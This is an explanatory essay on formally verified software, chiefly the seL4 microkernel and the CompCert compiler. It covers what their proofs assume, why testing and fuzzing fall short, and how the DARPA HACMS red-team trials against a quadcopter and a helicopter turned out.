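# Formally verified software that withstood red teams and fuzzing, and what it implies for AI safeguards

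## What a proof about software claims, and what attack and testing can show

Formal verification means proving mathematically, with a machine checking the proof, that software meets a written specification. Computer scientists have worked on such proofs since at least the 1960s, but until around 2010 they could not complete them for software of practical size. People soon tried hard to break some of the first practical programs with such proofs, and mostly failed. This is surprising because a strong enough search tends to find the flaw in any safeguard, whether the search is done by a hired attacker or by a machine trying billions of inputs. When a strong search fails to break verified software, the proof may have removed the flaws, or the search may have been too short or in the wrong places.

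Most of the evidence comes from a red-team exercise involving seL4 and random testing of CompCert. seL4 is a microkernel, a very small operating-system core that provides only basic mechanisms and isolates other programs from each other. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used it in a programme called HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems). *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that a red team, professional attackers hired to break a system, could not take over either a quadcopter or a helicopter that had been rebuilt around verified parts. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates C source code into instructions for a processor, and Xavier Leroy of the French institute Inria proved most of it correct. Csmith, a tool from the University of Utah, generates random C programs to find compiler bugs. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*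 (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports that about six CPU-years of testing CompCert with Csmith found no wrong translation in the proved part.

### One small function

Suppose a program has a buffer, a fixed block of 1,000 bytes of memory, and a function `clear(start, length)` that sets a stretch of it to zero. Both arguments are 32-bit whole numbers, from 0 to 4,294,967,295. The function must never write past the end of the buffer, because the memory there is used for other things, and attackers have long used such overflows to plant their own code. That rule, stated in precise mathematical terms, is a *specification*, a statement of what the software must do or must never do. The C code for `clear` is the *implementation*.

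A programmer would probably begin with a faulty check that allows the write only if start + length is at most 1,000. Sums of 32-bit numbers wrap round to zero when they pass the maximum, so a start of 4,294,967,295 and a length of 2 add up to 1. The check passes, and the function writes to memory some four billion bytes past the buffer. A sound version first checks that length is at most 1,000, and then that start is at most 1,000 − length, a subtraction that cannot wrap.

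The rule about the buffer's end is a weak specification, since a function that does nothing satisfies it. A full specification would say that if the stretch fits, those bytes become zero and nothing else changes, and that if it does not fit, nothing changes and the caller receives an error. *Functional correctness* is the property that the specification allows everything the code can do. Proving it against a full specification also rules out overflow. seL4's *What the Proof Implies* lists buffer overflows among the common faults that the kernel's proof excludes, provided the assumptions are true.

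For larger programs, a specification written entirely in terms of memory addresses would be unreadable. An abstract description might treat the buffer as a list and clearing as replacing part of the list with zeros, while the C code uses addresses and a loop. A *refinement* proof connects the two by showing that every behaviour of the more detailed description is also a behaviour of the more abstract one. *seL4*, a paper whose original version dates from 2009, explains the usual method. The kernel's developers define a relation between concrete and abstract states (here, "these 1,000 bytes hold the same values as this list"), then show that whenever the code takes a step from a related pair of states, the abstract description has a matching step that ends in another related pair. Many properties of the abstract description then hold for the code too, but not all of them. The proof doesn't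 cover how long a step takes, for instance, because the list doesn't represent time.

Proofs like this are far too long for a human referee to check, so people write them in a *proof assistant*, such as Isabelle/HOL for seL4 or Coq (now Rocq) for CompCert, which mechanically checks every step. The checker could itself have a bug, but the seL4 developers say that the checking part of Isabelle is small and separable from the rest, and that a sceptic could write an independent checker in a few hundred lines. That seems a good answer. The seL4 project's *What the Proofs Assume* advises anyone who worries about the proof to worry about its assumptions instead.

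Many of those assumptions concern other software and hardware. If the compiler mistranslates `clear`, or the processor subtracts wrongly, a proof about the C code doesn't rule out the resulting errors. The *trusted computing base* is everything that must work correctly for a security claim to hold, including parts nobody has proved correct. The word "trusted" is slightly misleading, because it means only that the claim depends on these parts, whether or not anyone has a particular reason to be confident in them.

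### Every input, or a sample of them

A short argument shows that the sound version of `clear` stays inside the buffer. If both checks pass, length is at most 1,000, so 1,000 − length cannot wrap. Start is at most that difference, so start + length is at most 1,000. Every byte the loop touches lies before position start + length, and so inside the buffer. This reasoning doesn't depend on the particular values of start and length, so it covers every pair. The same argument fails for the faulty version at the step that reveals the bug, because a *wrapped* sum of at most 1,000 does not imply a true sum of at most 1,000.

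Even a toy function like `clear`, with two 32-bit arguments, has 2^64 possible input pairs, about 18 billion billion. Testing them all at a billion a second would take about 585 years. Testers therefore try only a sample, and their chance of finding a flaw depends on how many inputs trigger it. The wrapping flaw affects roughly one pair in 4.3 million. Someone who tries a few thousand pairs will very likely miss it, while a machine testing a billion random pairs a second should find it within milliseconds.

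Random testing can miss rarer flaws. Suppose the machine runs for a whole day, 86 trillion random tests, without a failure. Standard statistics then gives 95% confidence that fewer than about one input in 29 trillion fails, but up to about 640,000 pairs could still fail. That is superb reliability for a user whose inputs arrive at random, but an attacker can choose the input and needs only one that fails.

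Tests can run every line of code and still miss bugs. The *seL4* paper gives the fragment `if (x < y) z = x/y else z = y/x`, for whole numbers x and y. Two tests, x = 4 with y = 2 and x = 8 with y = 16, run every line and take both branches. Yet the code divides by zero when x = 0 and y = −1, and again when x = −1 and y = 0. The paper counts these as the two remaining bugs. There is arguably a third, because dividing the most negative integer by −1 gives a result one too large for the type, and C leaves the outcome undefined. Anyone proving the code correct would have had to deal with that case too.

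*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that Edsger Dijkstra, who coined that maxim, allowed an exception for functions with few enough inputs to try them all. But even passing every possible test doesn't prove that the source code is correct. In *Exhaustive Testing is Not a Proof of Correctness*, John Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, presents a C function that should return its own argument and tests it on every value from −5 to 5. The function passes all eleven tests even though its body is empty. C doesn't define the value that such a function returns, and the compiled code happened to produce the right numbers. The tests checked only one executable, and another compiler could produce a different one from the same source.

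Real software also keeps state between calls, so there are far more situations to test than there are inputs to any single call. In *BP*, a paper on the fine print of security proofs, Murray and van Oorschot (2018) observe that testing with generated inputs also assumes something, namely that the software in use will never reach a state the tests did not visit. They put the chance that this holds for any non-trivial software close to zero, but admit that they are relying on intuition alone.

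### How a red team and a fuzzer search

A red team looks for flaws by studying how the system works. In HACMS, the attackers had six weeks with the source code and design documents, a white-box attack, but Fisher and colleagues note that physical access and attacks on the hardware were not allowed. An attacker with that access would read the check in `clear`, remember that 32-bit sums wrap, and try a pair of inputs chosen to exploit it. If a flaw is apparent from the code, it may take no more effort to find when it affects a single input out of 2^64 than when it is common. Red teams can also set aside the proved code and study how the parts fit together. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by members of the seL4 team, lists finding missed assumptions as one use of the helicopter trial.

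A red team cannot try every possible attack. Its members work from their ideas about what might be wrong, and nobody can say what share of the possible attacks those ideas cover. Six weeks without a successful attack is evidence about what that team could do in that time and under those rules, but not about techniques invented later.

*Fuzzing* tests software automatically with a very large number of generated inputs, rather than relying on an understanding of the program. It needs some signal that the software has failed. For `clear`, a memory-error detector could provide this by reporting writes outside the buffer. There is no such signal for a *miscompilation*, where a compiler silently produces machine code that doesn't do what the source program specifies. Yang and colleagues therefore compiled the same random program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs.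 If one output differs from the rest, the compiler that produced it is probably at fault.

A fuzzer's design limits which bugs it can find. In 2011 Csmith generated no floating-point numbers, strings or recursive functions, so it could not find a bug that needed one of those, however long it ran. Comparing compilers' results would also miss a mistake that every compiler made. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, though they never saw even two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong answer. Long campaigns also bring diminishing returns. Once developers have fixed the bugs that a generator triggers easily, they learn little from further hours without a failure about the bugs it triggers rarely or never.

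Failed searches for flaws do have one advantage over proofs, in that they test the real system. Murray and van Oorschot stress that a proof is a deduction about a mathematical model, while a claim that an actual system is secure is a claim about the world, which deduction alone cannot establish. An attack on an actual helicopter exercises the compiler, the processor and the configuration along with the proved code, so it can reveal mistakes in the model that the proof cannot. The proof, however, covers inputs that no attacker or fuzzer tried. This is a good reason to have more confidence in software with both kinds of evidence than in software with only one.

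### Where an attacker can still get in

Every verification result shows that code meets its specification if certain assumptions hold. People often forget that condition. In February 2018 Murray and van Oorschot counted over 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 alongside terms such as "unhackable" or "bug free", although the project's own FAQ explains why the proofs don't guarantee this. The kernel's developers write in *seL4* that the proof leaves an attacker to target the assumptions and the specification rather than the 7,500 lines of C it covers. An attacker can also look for flaws in code the proof doesn't cover.

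A proof can rest on a false assumption. The proof about `clear` assumes that a memory cell changes only when an instruction writes to it. This is untrue on many chips, where row-hammer attacks flip bits in a cell by repeatedly accessing its neighbours. Murray and van Oorschot point out that such an attack does not refute the theorem, which remains true of the model.

Their other example is even more similar to `clear`. A line of code reads element i of an array only if i is below the array's length. Before 2018, someone could have modelled the processor and proved that this line affects only the parts of the cache, the processor's fast working memory, that hold the array and the variables. Then the Spectre attack became public. Although the bounds check is correct, many modern processors guess its result before it finishes, fetch the out-of-bounds element, and leave a trace in the cache that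 an attacker can exploit.

Specifications fail mostly because they leave something out. The rule for `clear` forbids writing past the end of a buffer but does not mention reading. Heartbleed, the 2014 flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library, came from a missing bounds check on a read, and it let attackers steal secret keys from other people's computers. A flawless proof that OpenSSL never *writes* out of bounds could have left Heartbleed in place. *The Proof*, by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, warns that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". A proof assistant is little help here because it has no access to what the author wanted.

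Somebody has to read the specification, which is difficult. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, reported that he needed about a week of work to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to give two lectures on it. The seL4 project also runs ordinary tests on its proved code, partly to check that the specification describes what the developers intended.

The proof about `clear` doesn't cover the program's other functions, so one of them can overrun the buffer while the proof remains sound. Yang and colleagues remark that even in verified software, parsers, libraries and file handling usually remain unproved. Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, warns that some configurations of the seL4 kernel are unverified, and that building on a verified one does not by itself make the whole system verified.

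The distinction between unproved code and assumptions partly depends on how code is classified. seL4's list of assumptions includes its hand-written assembly code and start-up code, which the proof takes to be correct. The distinction still matters in practice because engineers can read and test such code, and may one day prove it correct, but they can only learn by experiment how a memory chip behaves when someone rapidly and repeatedly accesses the same rows.

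## What was proved about the seL4 kernel

A kernel runs in the processor's most privileged mode, with unlimited access to memory and devices, so a single bug in it can damage anything else on the machine. seL4's developers therefore kept nearly everything out of the kernel. Even device drivers, the code that operates a camera or a network card, run as ordinary programs. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) gives the fullest account of what remains in the kernel and what the team proved about it.

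### Threads, messages and capabilities

The kernel mainly provides threads, address spaces and messages. A thread is a running sequence of instructions. Its address space determines which parts of physical memory it can access and whether it can write to them. Threads send each other messages through an *endpoint*, which does not store messages, so a sender normally waits until a receiver is ready. Threads, endpoints and the tables that define address spaces are *kernel objects*, small data structures that only the kernel can access directly.

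A program on seL4 can use an object only if it holds a *capability*, a token that combines a reference to that object with a set of rights over it. For example, a thread cannot stop another thread unless it holds a capability to that thread's object. On most desktop systems, by contrast, a program can do whatever its user can do, such as open any of the user's files. seL4 stores capabilities in kernel objects, so a program cannot forge one by writing the right bytes. Programs make requests to the kernel through six system calls, and all require a capability except the one that offers the processor to another thread.

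A capability for sending messages can carry a *badge*, a number that the kernel delivers with every message and that the sender cannot alter. A program that serves many clients can use the badges to tell them apart. Capabilities also control memory. To create a new thread or endpoint, a program must hold a capability to some free memory and give up part of it, and the kernel builds the object there.

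### From the specification to machine code

The proof connects four descriptions of the seL4 kernel. The scheduler, which decides which thread runs next, shows how they differ. In the abstract specification, the scheduler picks any thread that is ready to run, or else an idle thread that does nothing. In the executable specification, it searches a set of queues in order of priority and lets threads of equal priority take turns. The C code does this with pointers, arrays and tightly packed bits. The last description is the machine code that the processor runs.

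The developers wrote the executable specification as a prototype in Haskell, a language close enough to mathematics that a tool could translate it into Isabelle. They could also run the prototype on simulated hardware, with real programs on top. They then wrote the C code by hand, because Haskell programs need a lot of supporting code that would have been hard to verify.

The design proof shows that the executable specification refines the abstract one, and it rules out faulty algorithms. The scheduler's queues, for instance, duplicate information that the thread objects already hold, so Klein and colleagues had to prove that the two copies always agree. Most of the work went into proving more than 150 *invariants*, facts that are true before and after every kernel operation.

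Some of these invariants make it safe to reuse memory. Suppose a program wants to reuse a region that once held a thread object. If anything still refers to the old thread, the kernel might later treat the region's new contents as a thread, and an attacker could exploit that. Searching all of memory for leftover references would be slow. seL4 instead checks whether the capability to the region has any descendants in a tree that records which capability was derived from which. In simplified form, the argument that this check is enough goes as follows:

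1. Any capability to an object in the region must be a descendant of the region's own capability. If there are no descendants, there are no capabilities to objects in the region.
2. If an object contains references to other objects, a capability to it exists somewhere. So no object in the region contains references.
3. Whenever object x refers to object y, y contains a reference that leads back to x. Since no object in the region contains references, nothing elsewhere refers to one.

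The argument holds only if every operation in the kernel preserves all the invariants it uses, which the team also had to prove.

The C proof shows that the C code refines the executable specification. It rules out coding errors such as wrong constants, null pointer dereferences and operations that C leaves undefined. Refinement is transitive, so the C code also refines the abstract specification. If the assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes, every system call finishes, and no malformed argument can subvert the kernel. The model allows user programs to make any change to the memory they can access, so these results cover malicious programs as well as buggy ones.

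In 2009 the proof stopped at the C code, so the result depended on GCC, an ordinary unverified compiler. The team first tried replacing GCC with CompCert, a verified compiler, but the verified kernel crashed. The scripts that link the compiled pieces together were at fault, not the kernel or the compiler, because they relied on GCC behavior that the C standard doesn't guarantee. This was easy to fix, but kernel programmers also break the C standard on purpose in a few places, for example by turning numbers into pointers. As the team understood it, CompCert's theorem covers only programs that obey the standard.

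The team therefore checked GCC's output directly. They derived what each function's machine code does from a mathematical model of ARM instructions, which its makers had tested extensively against real chips. Automatic solvers then proved that this behaviour refines that function's C version. The binary proof rules out errors by the compiler and the linker. It also removes the risk that the team had misunderstood what the C meant, because it shows that the machine code matches their understanding, even where that differs from the C standard.

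In 2014 the binary proof worked for every function in the original verification, except those that operate the hardware directly, when GCC 4.5.1 used a modest level of optimisation. At the higher level that developers normally used, it succeeded for 214 of 266 functions. The modest level typically made system calls 15 to 25 per cent slower, so users had to choose between speed and a proof that covered the machine code. The binary proof depends on the solvers and a purpose-built tool as well as on Isabelle. Klein and colleagues call this a huge improvement over trusting the whole compiler, which seems right, although the result is a little less certain than the rest of the chain.

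### The bugs that turned up

Before the C proof began in earnest, students had used the kernel in projects and other developers had started adapting it to Intel processors. This work uncovered 16 defects in the C code, and the proof uncovered another 144. They were mainly typos, misreadings of the design, and places someone had forgotten to update after a change. For example, the interrupt controller on ARM returns 0xFF when no interrupt is waiting, but one line of code compared the result with NULL. None of the 144 involved a faulty algorithm, yet many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

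The design proof had already caught the faulty algorithms. It led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. About half of these fixed bugs, such as missing checks on input from user programs, and the rest made the proof easier. In a talk, Heiser (2009), one of the kernel's designers, gave slightly higher numbers: about 150 bugs in the specification, 150 in the design and 160 in the C code. His 160 presumably combines the 16 and the 144.

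The 16 came from early use and, by Heiser's figures, about two months of debugging and testing, so comparing them with the 144 is not a fair measure of what testing can find. A long fuzzing campaign might have found many of the typos. The figures do show that code several groups were already using still contained well over a hundred mistakes, most of them simple.

seL4 has an optional *fast path*, a hand-tuned shortcut for the most common kinds of message. In 2009 it was still unproved and took 224 processor cycles per message. When the team later verified it, they found a few defects in rare cases. Some of the original speed had come from leaving out checks that the kernel needed, and adding them raised the time to 259 cycles. Further tuning brought it back down to 227.

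These proofs cannot catch a mistake in the abstract specification. According to *seL4*, the specification is a third of the size of the C code and uses concepts that are simpler to reason about. Later proofs provided a better safeguard by showing that the specification has the security properties people want from a kernel.

### Three security theorems

All three theorems depend on a *policy*, a simplified map of what each component may do to the others. A real system can contain thousands of objects, so the designer groups them under a few labels, roughly one per component, and lists each label's rights over the others. These include the rights to read, write, send, receive, *grant* (pass on capabilities) and *control* (determine another component's behaviour completely). A state of the system fits the policy if no component has more authority than the policy gives it.

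*Authority confinement* is the theorem that if state s fits policy p, then every state the kernel can reach from s in one step also fits p. Repeating the argument covers any number of steps, so a component can never acquire authority that the policy doesn't already give it. The policy must not give the running component control over another label or let any label grant capabilities to another, and it must give each label full authority over itself. If two components need to pass capabilities to each other, the designer therefore has to put them under one label, and the theorem then provides no protection between them.

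The *integrity* theorem guarantees that, while a component is running, the kernel makes only changes that the policy permits that component to cause. A right to write to a page of memory permits changes only to that page, and a right to read permits none. The theorem covers one step at a time. Authority confinement guarantees that the same policy still applies at the next step, so together they cover a whole run.

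Confidentiality is harder to define, because a component can read a secret without changing anything but itself. The seL4 team proved a version of *intransitive noninterference*, which compares pairs of runs. Let P be the component that might learn something and Q the component now running. Take two states of the system that are identical in everything P may observe. If the policy allows information to flow from Q to P, the states must also be identical in everything Q may observe. Everything else may differ. After one step from each state, everything P may observe must still be identical, so that P learns nothing from the parts that differed. "Intransitive" means that a policy can allow information to flow from a secret component to an encryption component, and from there to the network, without allowing it to flow directly from the secret component to the network.

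The team proved all three theorems about the abstract specification and used refinement to extend them to the C code. This did not work for confidentiality at first, because the specification left some choices open. Suppose a specification allows a public variable to be 0 or 1. Code that sets it to 0 when a secret is true and to 1 otherwise obeys the specification but reveals the secret. The team had to write a version of the abstract specification without open choices of this kind. They also had to change the scheduler, because its decisions about what to run next could depend on, and so reveal, what components were doing. The new scheduler switches between groups of threads in a fixed rotation, and confidentiality holds between these groups, not between arbitrary threads.

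The confidentiality proof revealed ways for information to leak that surprised even people who had worked on seL4 for years. Klein and colleagues treat most of them as conditions on how to configure the kernel rather than as defects in the code. For example, no group may have the power to destroy something it shares with another, and all interrupts except the timer's must be off, so drivers have to keep checking whether their devices need attention. If a system doesn't meet these conditions, its kernel still matches its specification, but the confidentiality theorem doesn't apply.

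### A hostile sender

Suppose a system contains components A and B, joined by one endpoint. A holds a capability to send to it, without the right to grant, and B holds a capability to receive from it. They share no memory, and neither has any other authority over the other. An attacker now takes complete control of A and can run any code and make any system call. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* uses this example and limits the possible changes to A itself and to B's thread state and message buffer. The endpoint belongs on the list too, since the kernel has to keep track of who is waiting there. In full, A can change:

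- anything that belongs to A, including its memory, its threads and the capabilities it stores;
- the endpoint's queue, where A waits if B isn't ready;
- whether B is waiting or running, since the arrival of a message wakes B up;
- the registers or buffer in which B receives the message, which A can fill with whatever it likes.

Component A cannot change the rest of component B's memory, the kernel's own code, or any third component. It cannot stop B's thread, because it has no capability to that thread's object. If each sender's capability has its own badge, A also cannot impersonate another sender. Authority confinement guarantees that these limits still hold after a million system calls.

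Integrity doesn't guarantee that B handles the message correctly. If the code B uses to read messages has a bug, A may be able to exploit it and take over B. The attacker would then have the authority of both components but no more, so a designer can work out the possible damage by treating both as hostile. Integrity also doesn't prevent A from withholding messages that B needs.

The endpoint also carries information from B to A, because A waits until B takes the message and so can observe something about what B is doing. Under the confidentiality rules, the endpoint is therefore a two-way channel. A designer who needs a one-way channel has to use a different kind of object, which lets the sender carry on without waiting.

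### Assumptions and gaps

The binary proof removed the need to assume that the compiler is correct, but it still assumes that the hardware, the hand-written assembly code and the start-up code are. The hardware assumption can fail in ordinary ways. On one development board, the team often saw interrupts that their model ruled out. They could have changed the model to allow for these interrupts, but only after noticing them.

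The start-up code, about 1,200 lines in the original version, is still unproved, according to *Verified Configurations*, the seL4 project's list of the proofs each version has.

Direct memory access is probably the gap that matters most to designers of real systems. It lets a device such as a network controller write to memory while bypassing the processor, and therefore the tables that keep components apart. The device's driver runs as an ordinary program, but an attacker who controls it could tell the device to overwrite B or even the kernel. The security theorems effectively assume that direct memory access is off. Many chips can restrict which memory a device may reach, but none of the verified configurations covers that mechanism. A designer who needs direct memory access must therefore trust either the driver or some unproved code.

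*seL4 State of the Union* (Heiser, 2020) claims the best possible guarantee of spatial isolation for the kernel but no guarantee of temporal isolation, because the models leave out time. A hostile component might slow another down until it misses a deadline, or learn a secret by measuring its own speed. The team did calculate how long the kernel can delay its response to an interrupt. On one ARM board, the safe upper limit was 481 microseconds, and the longest delay they measured was 95 microseconds. Their first analysis had given a limit of about a second, and they changed the kernel to reduce it. The limit is useful for designing control systems, but it doesn't prevent leaks through timing.

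Finally, the security theorems assume a starting state that already fits the policy, so something has to hand out the capabilities correctly first. The quadcopter's software, for example, involved tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, too many to set up by hand. Designers instead write a description of the layout they want, and a program called the initialiser creates it at start-up. Klein and colleagues proved that a model of the initialiser either halts the machine or produces a state that matches the description, but they left verifying the initialiser's C code for future work. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports the same result without mentioning this limit. The limit matters because a bug in the C code could give a component a capability it shouldn't have, and the kernel would then enforce the wrong policy.

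### Which versions have which proofs

"seL4" refers to many slightly different kernels, because the code varies with the processor and the features a user switches on. The table shows the status of each proof in the project's list as of May 2026. A dash means the list shows no such proof.

| Version | Processor and board | C code meets specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Machine code | System set-up |
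|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARM | 32-bit ARMv7, Sabre Lite | Yes, with fast path | Both | Yes | Yes |
| ARM | ARMv7, IMX8MM-EVK | Yes, with fast path | – | – | – |
| ARM, hypervisor | ARMv7, Tegra TK1 and Odroid XU4 | Yes, with fast path | – | – | – |
| AArch64, hypervisor | 64-bit ARMv8, Tegra X2 | Yes, with fast path | Integrity in progress | – | – |
| RISC-V | 64-bit, HiFive | Yes; fast path in progress | Both | – | – |
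| x86 | 64-bit Intel-type | Yes, without fast path | – | – | – |
| ARM, mixed-criticality | ARMv7, Sabre Lite | Design proof only | – | – | – |
| RISC-V, mixed-criticality | 64-bit, HiFive | Design proof done; C proof in progress | – | – | – |
| Any multicore version | – | – | – | – | – |

Only one version of seL4, for a 32-bit ARM chip, has the full set of proofs. Hypervisor versions can run a whole guest operating system such as Linux inside one component, which is how designers usually keep old software, but none of them has a finished security proof. The current list of proofs may understate what exists for RISC-V. Heiser (2021), in *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*, announced a proof down to the machine code, the first for a 64-bit processor, but the list doesn't include it.

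The list also covers only some of the hardware in use. *The Next 700 Verified seL4 Platforms* (Klein, 2025) names 29 platforms that seL4 runs on and presents work on extending the proofs to more of them. In its 2024 status slides, the seL4 project counted 18 of 32 configurations as verified and aimed for 90 to 100 per cent. It scheduled the integrity proof for 64-bit ARM for early 2025, but the proof was still unfinished more than a year later.

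The mixed-criticality version of seL4 addresses part of the problem with time by requiring programs to have a capability to use processor time. It is for machines that run vital and less vital software on the same processor. In a 2022 roadmap, Proofcraft, a company that works on the proofs, expected to make this version the default once all the existing proofs covered it. Until the C proofs are complete, designers have to choose between better control over time and proved C code.

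Multicore processors are a larger gap, since most processors now have several cores and the proofs assume that only one runs the kernel. When two cores execute kernel code at once, each can change data that the other is using, so the invariants have to hold for every possible interleaving of their operations. By 2013, an experimental multicore version had a formal argument that carried over much of the original correctness proof. The project now plans to use a *multikernel*, which runs a separate copy of the kernel on each core, so that much of the single-core reasoning should still apply.

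## The red-team trials of the quadcopter and the helicopter

HACMS put seL4 inside real vehicles and paid professionals to attack them. The programme ran from 2012 to 2017 in three 18-month phases and covered ground vehicles and two aircraft. One aircraft was a small commercial quadcopter running open-source software, so everyone in the programme could study it. The other was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 4,700-pound helicopter that can fly itself or carry a pilot. Only researchers with ties to Boeing had access to it. The builders developed their techniques on the quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the helicopter.

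### The attackers and their rules

Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), the red team's final report, names three members: Draper, a non-profit engineering company; Assured Information Security, a company that tests systems by breaking into them; and Oxford University. Assured Information Security did most of the attacking. Its testers read the design documents, watched the vehicle in normal use, and sketched how they expected such a system to work, including guesses about where the developers had run short of time or made concessions. They then took the software apart to check those guesses and wrote a test for each weakness they suspected.

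Draper and Oxford also used formal methods to look for flaws. They built tools that turn C code into a mathematical model and check whether the model refines a specification. These tools could handle only small pieces of software, and one of the proofs covered a program that only blinked two lights. The attacks on whole vehicles therefore depended mainly on the testers' skill.

To set a baseline, the red team attacked every vehicle before it was rebuilt. It then assessed the new versions at the end of each phase. In the trials that Fisher and colleagues describe, the attackers had six weeks and access to all the source code and design documents. The rules excluded physical access because DARPA cared most about remote attacks, which can hit many vehicles at once over a wide area. The rules also excluded attacks on the hardware, to keep the programme manageable.

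The builders also limited the attacks they would defend against. In *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, Cofer, Gacek and colleagues assume that any command from an authorised user is legitimate, even one that crashes the aircraft. Someone who steals an authorised user's identity can therefore do anything that user could. They also accept that an attacker can always jam the radio, so they require only that the aircraft behave sensibly when it loses contact.

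Cofer and colleagues call the red team "friendly adversaries" because it told the builders about the flaws it found so that they could fix them in the next version. This was a good way to make the vehicles safer, but it makes the results harder to interpret, since by the end the software had been through several rounds of ordinary bug fixing as well as formal verification.

### The baseline and Phase 1

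The attackers connected to the original quadcopter in flight, commanded it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and then flew the quadcopter themselves. Fisher and colleagues suggest the manufacturer had worried more about making sure somebody could always control it than about keeping strangers out. The red team reportedly compromised the helicopter within an hour, and it found serious flaws in every other vehicle.

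The baseline shows that the attackers were competent, so their later failures are some evidence that the software was secure. But the baseline is only weak evidence that the same team would have found a subtle flaw in six weeks, because a quadcopter that accepts commands from strangers doesn't take much skill to hijack.

The builders delivered their first new quadcopter after 16 months. They had given it a slightly more powerful processor and rewritten much of its software in Ivory, a new language that compiles to C but forbids the operations behind most memory errors. An Ivory program can't do arithmetic on pointers, for example, and all its arrays have fixed lengths. The new quadcopter also authenticated its messages, checking whether each command came from someone with the right credentials.

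Fisher and colleagues list three properties that the builders proved about this version:

- Its software is memory-safe, so attacks that rely on memory errors don't work.
- It drops any message that is malformed or not authenticated.
- If a valid message reaches the quadcopter, the motor controller eventually acts on it.

After six weeks, the red team had not managed to hack into the quadcopter. A penetration tester at DARPA said it was probably the most secure drone in the world.

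This version of the quadcopter did not run seL4, so the kernel's proofs cannot explain why the attackers failed in Phase 1. Its small processor had no hardware for keeping programs out of each other's memory, so no operating system could have isolated them. An attacker might have used a memory error in one task to overwrite any other task. The builders relied on Ivory to prevent such errors.

The helicopter did run seL4 in Phase 1, but Boeing simply put the mission computer's existing software, along with its Linux system, in a single virtual machine on top of the kernel. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that can run a whole operating system. This setup couldn't protect one part of the old software from another, because seL4 can only isolate programs that the designer has put in separate compartments.

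### Attackers who start inside

In Phase 2 the builders made the quadcopter more like the helicopter by giving it two computers. The flight computer kept the aircraft stable. The mission computer, which now ran seL4, handled communication with the ground and carried the camera software. The builders left the camera software unverified on purpose and ran it on Linux, because designers can rarely replace all the software in a real system.

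Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017), the builders' final report, describes how a command travels through the finished quadcopter:

1. The radio driver receives a message from the ground and passes it to a component that decrypts it.
2. If the message is genuine, it goes on to a central server.
3. The server sends the command through two more components to the flight computer.

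The camera's Linux system runs in a virtual machine that can communicate only with the server. It can send the server only rectangles that mark where it has found an object of a certain colour in the picture. An attacker who takes over Linux can send false rectangles, but the design gives them no way to send a flight command.

The builders checked the design for mistakes with a tool called Resolute, which works on a model that lists every component and the connections between them. For the quadcopter, Resolute computed which components a message could reach before being decrypted, and checked that none of these had access to the motor controller. In an early test, it detected that a safety controller in the model could send commands to the aircraft without decrypting them.

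This check is only useful if the real system has no connections that are missing from the model. If the camera software could write directly to the server's memory, for example, an attacker could insert a command after the decryption step, and the model would still look safe. The seL4 kernel prevents this by giving each component capabilities only for the connections in the design.

For the second trial, the builders gave the red team root access to the camera's Linux system, so the attackers could run any code they liked there and try to break out. After six weeks, they had not escaped from the partition or disrupted operations on either aircraft, according to Fisher and colleagues. They had also not found a way to break in remotely. In one test, they attacked from inside the quadcopter while it was flying. They destroyed the camera application, but the quadcopter kept flying normally.

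The helicopter flew with its new software on 24 July 2015. Its safety pilot, who could override the computers at any time, noticed no difference in handling. This answered a common worry that verified software would be too slow for a real aircraft, although the flight was not a security test.

### Staged attacks in the air and in public

Phase 3 ended with a better-known flight on 9 February 2017, near Boeing's site in Mesa, Arizona. The helicopter faced two attacks, both starting from the premise that somebody had already tampered with it. The plan was to fly first with the old software and then with the new.

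One attack came through the mission computer's USB socket, which normally holds a drive for recording data. The red team built a device that fitted the socket and planted a virus that repeatedly ordered the camera to fold itself away, which would have ended a surveillance mission. The attack works on the old software because nothing separates the data recorder from the camera. In the new version, the recorder had its own Linux system in its own virtual machine, and the virus could not get out. The earlier trials had excluded attacks like this one because somebody has to plug in the device.

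For the other attack, Boeing altered its own camera software to imitate sabotage by a supplier. The helicopter has a mode in which it circles whatever point the camera is aimed at. The altered software reported that the camera was aimed at a mountain just outside the permitted area. Isolation couldn't prevent the false report, because the camera software is supposed to report where the camera is aimed. The builders had added a separate component, a geofence, that continually compares the helicopter's position and velocity with a boundary. If the helicopter is about to cross the boundary, the geofence makes it circle where it is.

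The two attacks illustrate different kinds of protection. The kernel can stop a component from using a channel it shouldn't have. If a component sends false information through a channel it is allowed to use, another part of the system has to detect the problem. The geofence can do this because it has its own rule about where the helicopter may go, and that rule doesn't depend on whether the camera's information is true.

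The flight was a demonstration in which the participants chose both attacks beforehand and expected the new software to withstand them. It showed that the defences worked on a real helicopter in the air, but it is weak evidence about attacks that nobody had planned for.

In April 2017 the builders gave a similar demonstration with the quadcopter in Sterling, Virginia. The attackers entered the camera's Linux system through its unprotected Wi-Fi connection. In the insecure version of the software, they could read memory outside the virtual machine. They found the keys that protect communication with the ground, replaced them with their own, and landed the quadcopter in "hostile territory". In the secure version, they saw only blank memory. They then started a program that copies itself until the computer runs out of resources. This crashed Linux and the camera software, but the operator kept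 control of the quadcopter and restarted Linux within seconds.

This was the closest HACMS came to comparing two versions of the same design, but it was not a fair test of verification. Rockwell Collins acknowledges that the insecure version "happens to include a security vulnerability", and doesn't identify that version's kernel. The demonstration shows how much damage an attacker can do through a flaw in the isolation around Linux, but not how often an unverified kernel would have such a flaw.

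In August 2021, DARPA brought the technology to DEF CON, a large hacker convention in Las Vegas, and the attendees failed to break in. The convention brings together many people with different ideas, which is an advantage over a single red team. But it lasts only a few days, and it is hard to know how seriously anyone tried. I give this test much less weight than six weeks of paid work with the source code.

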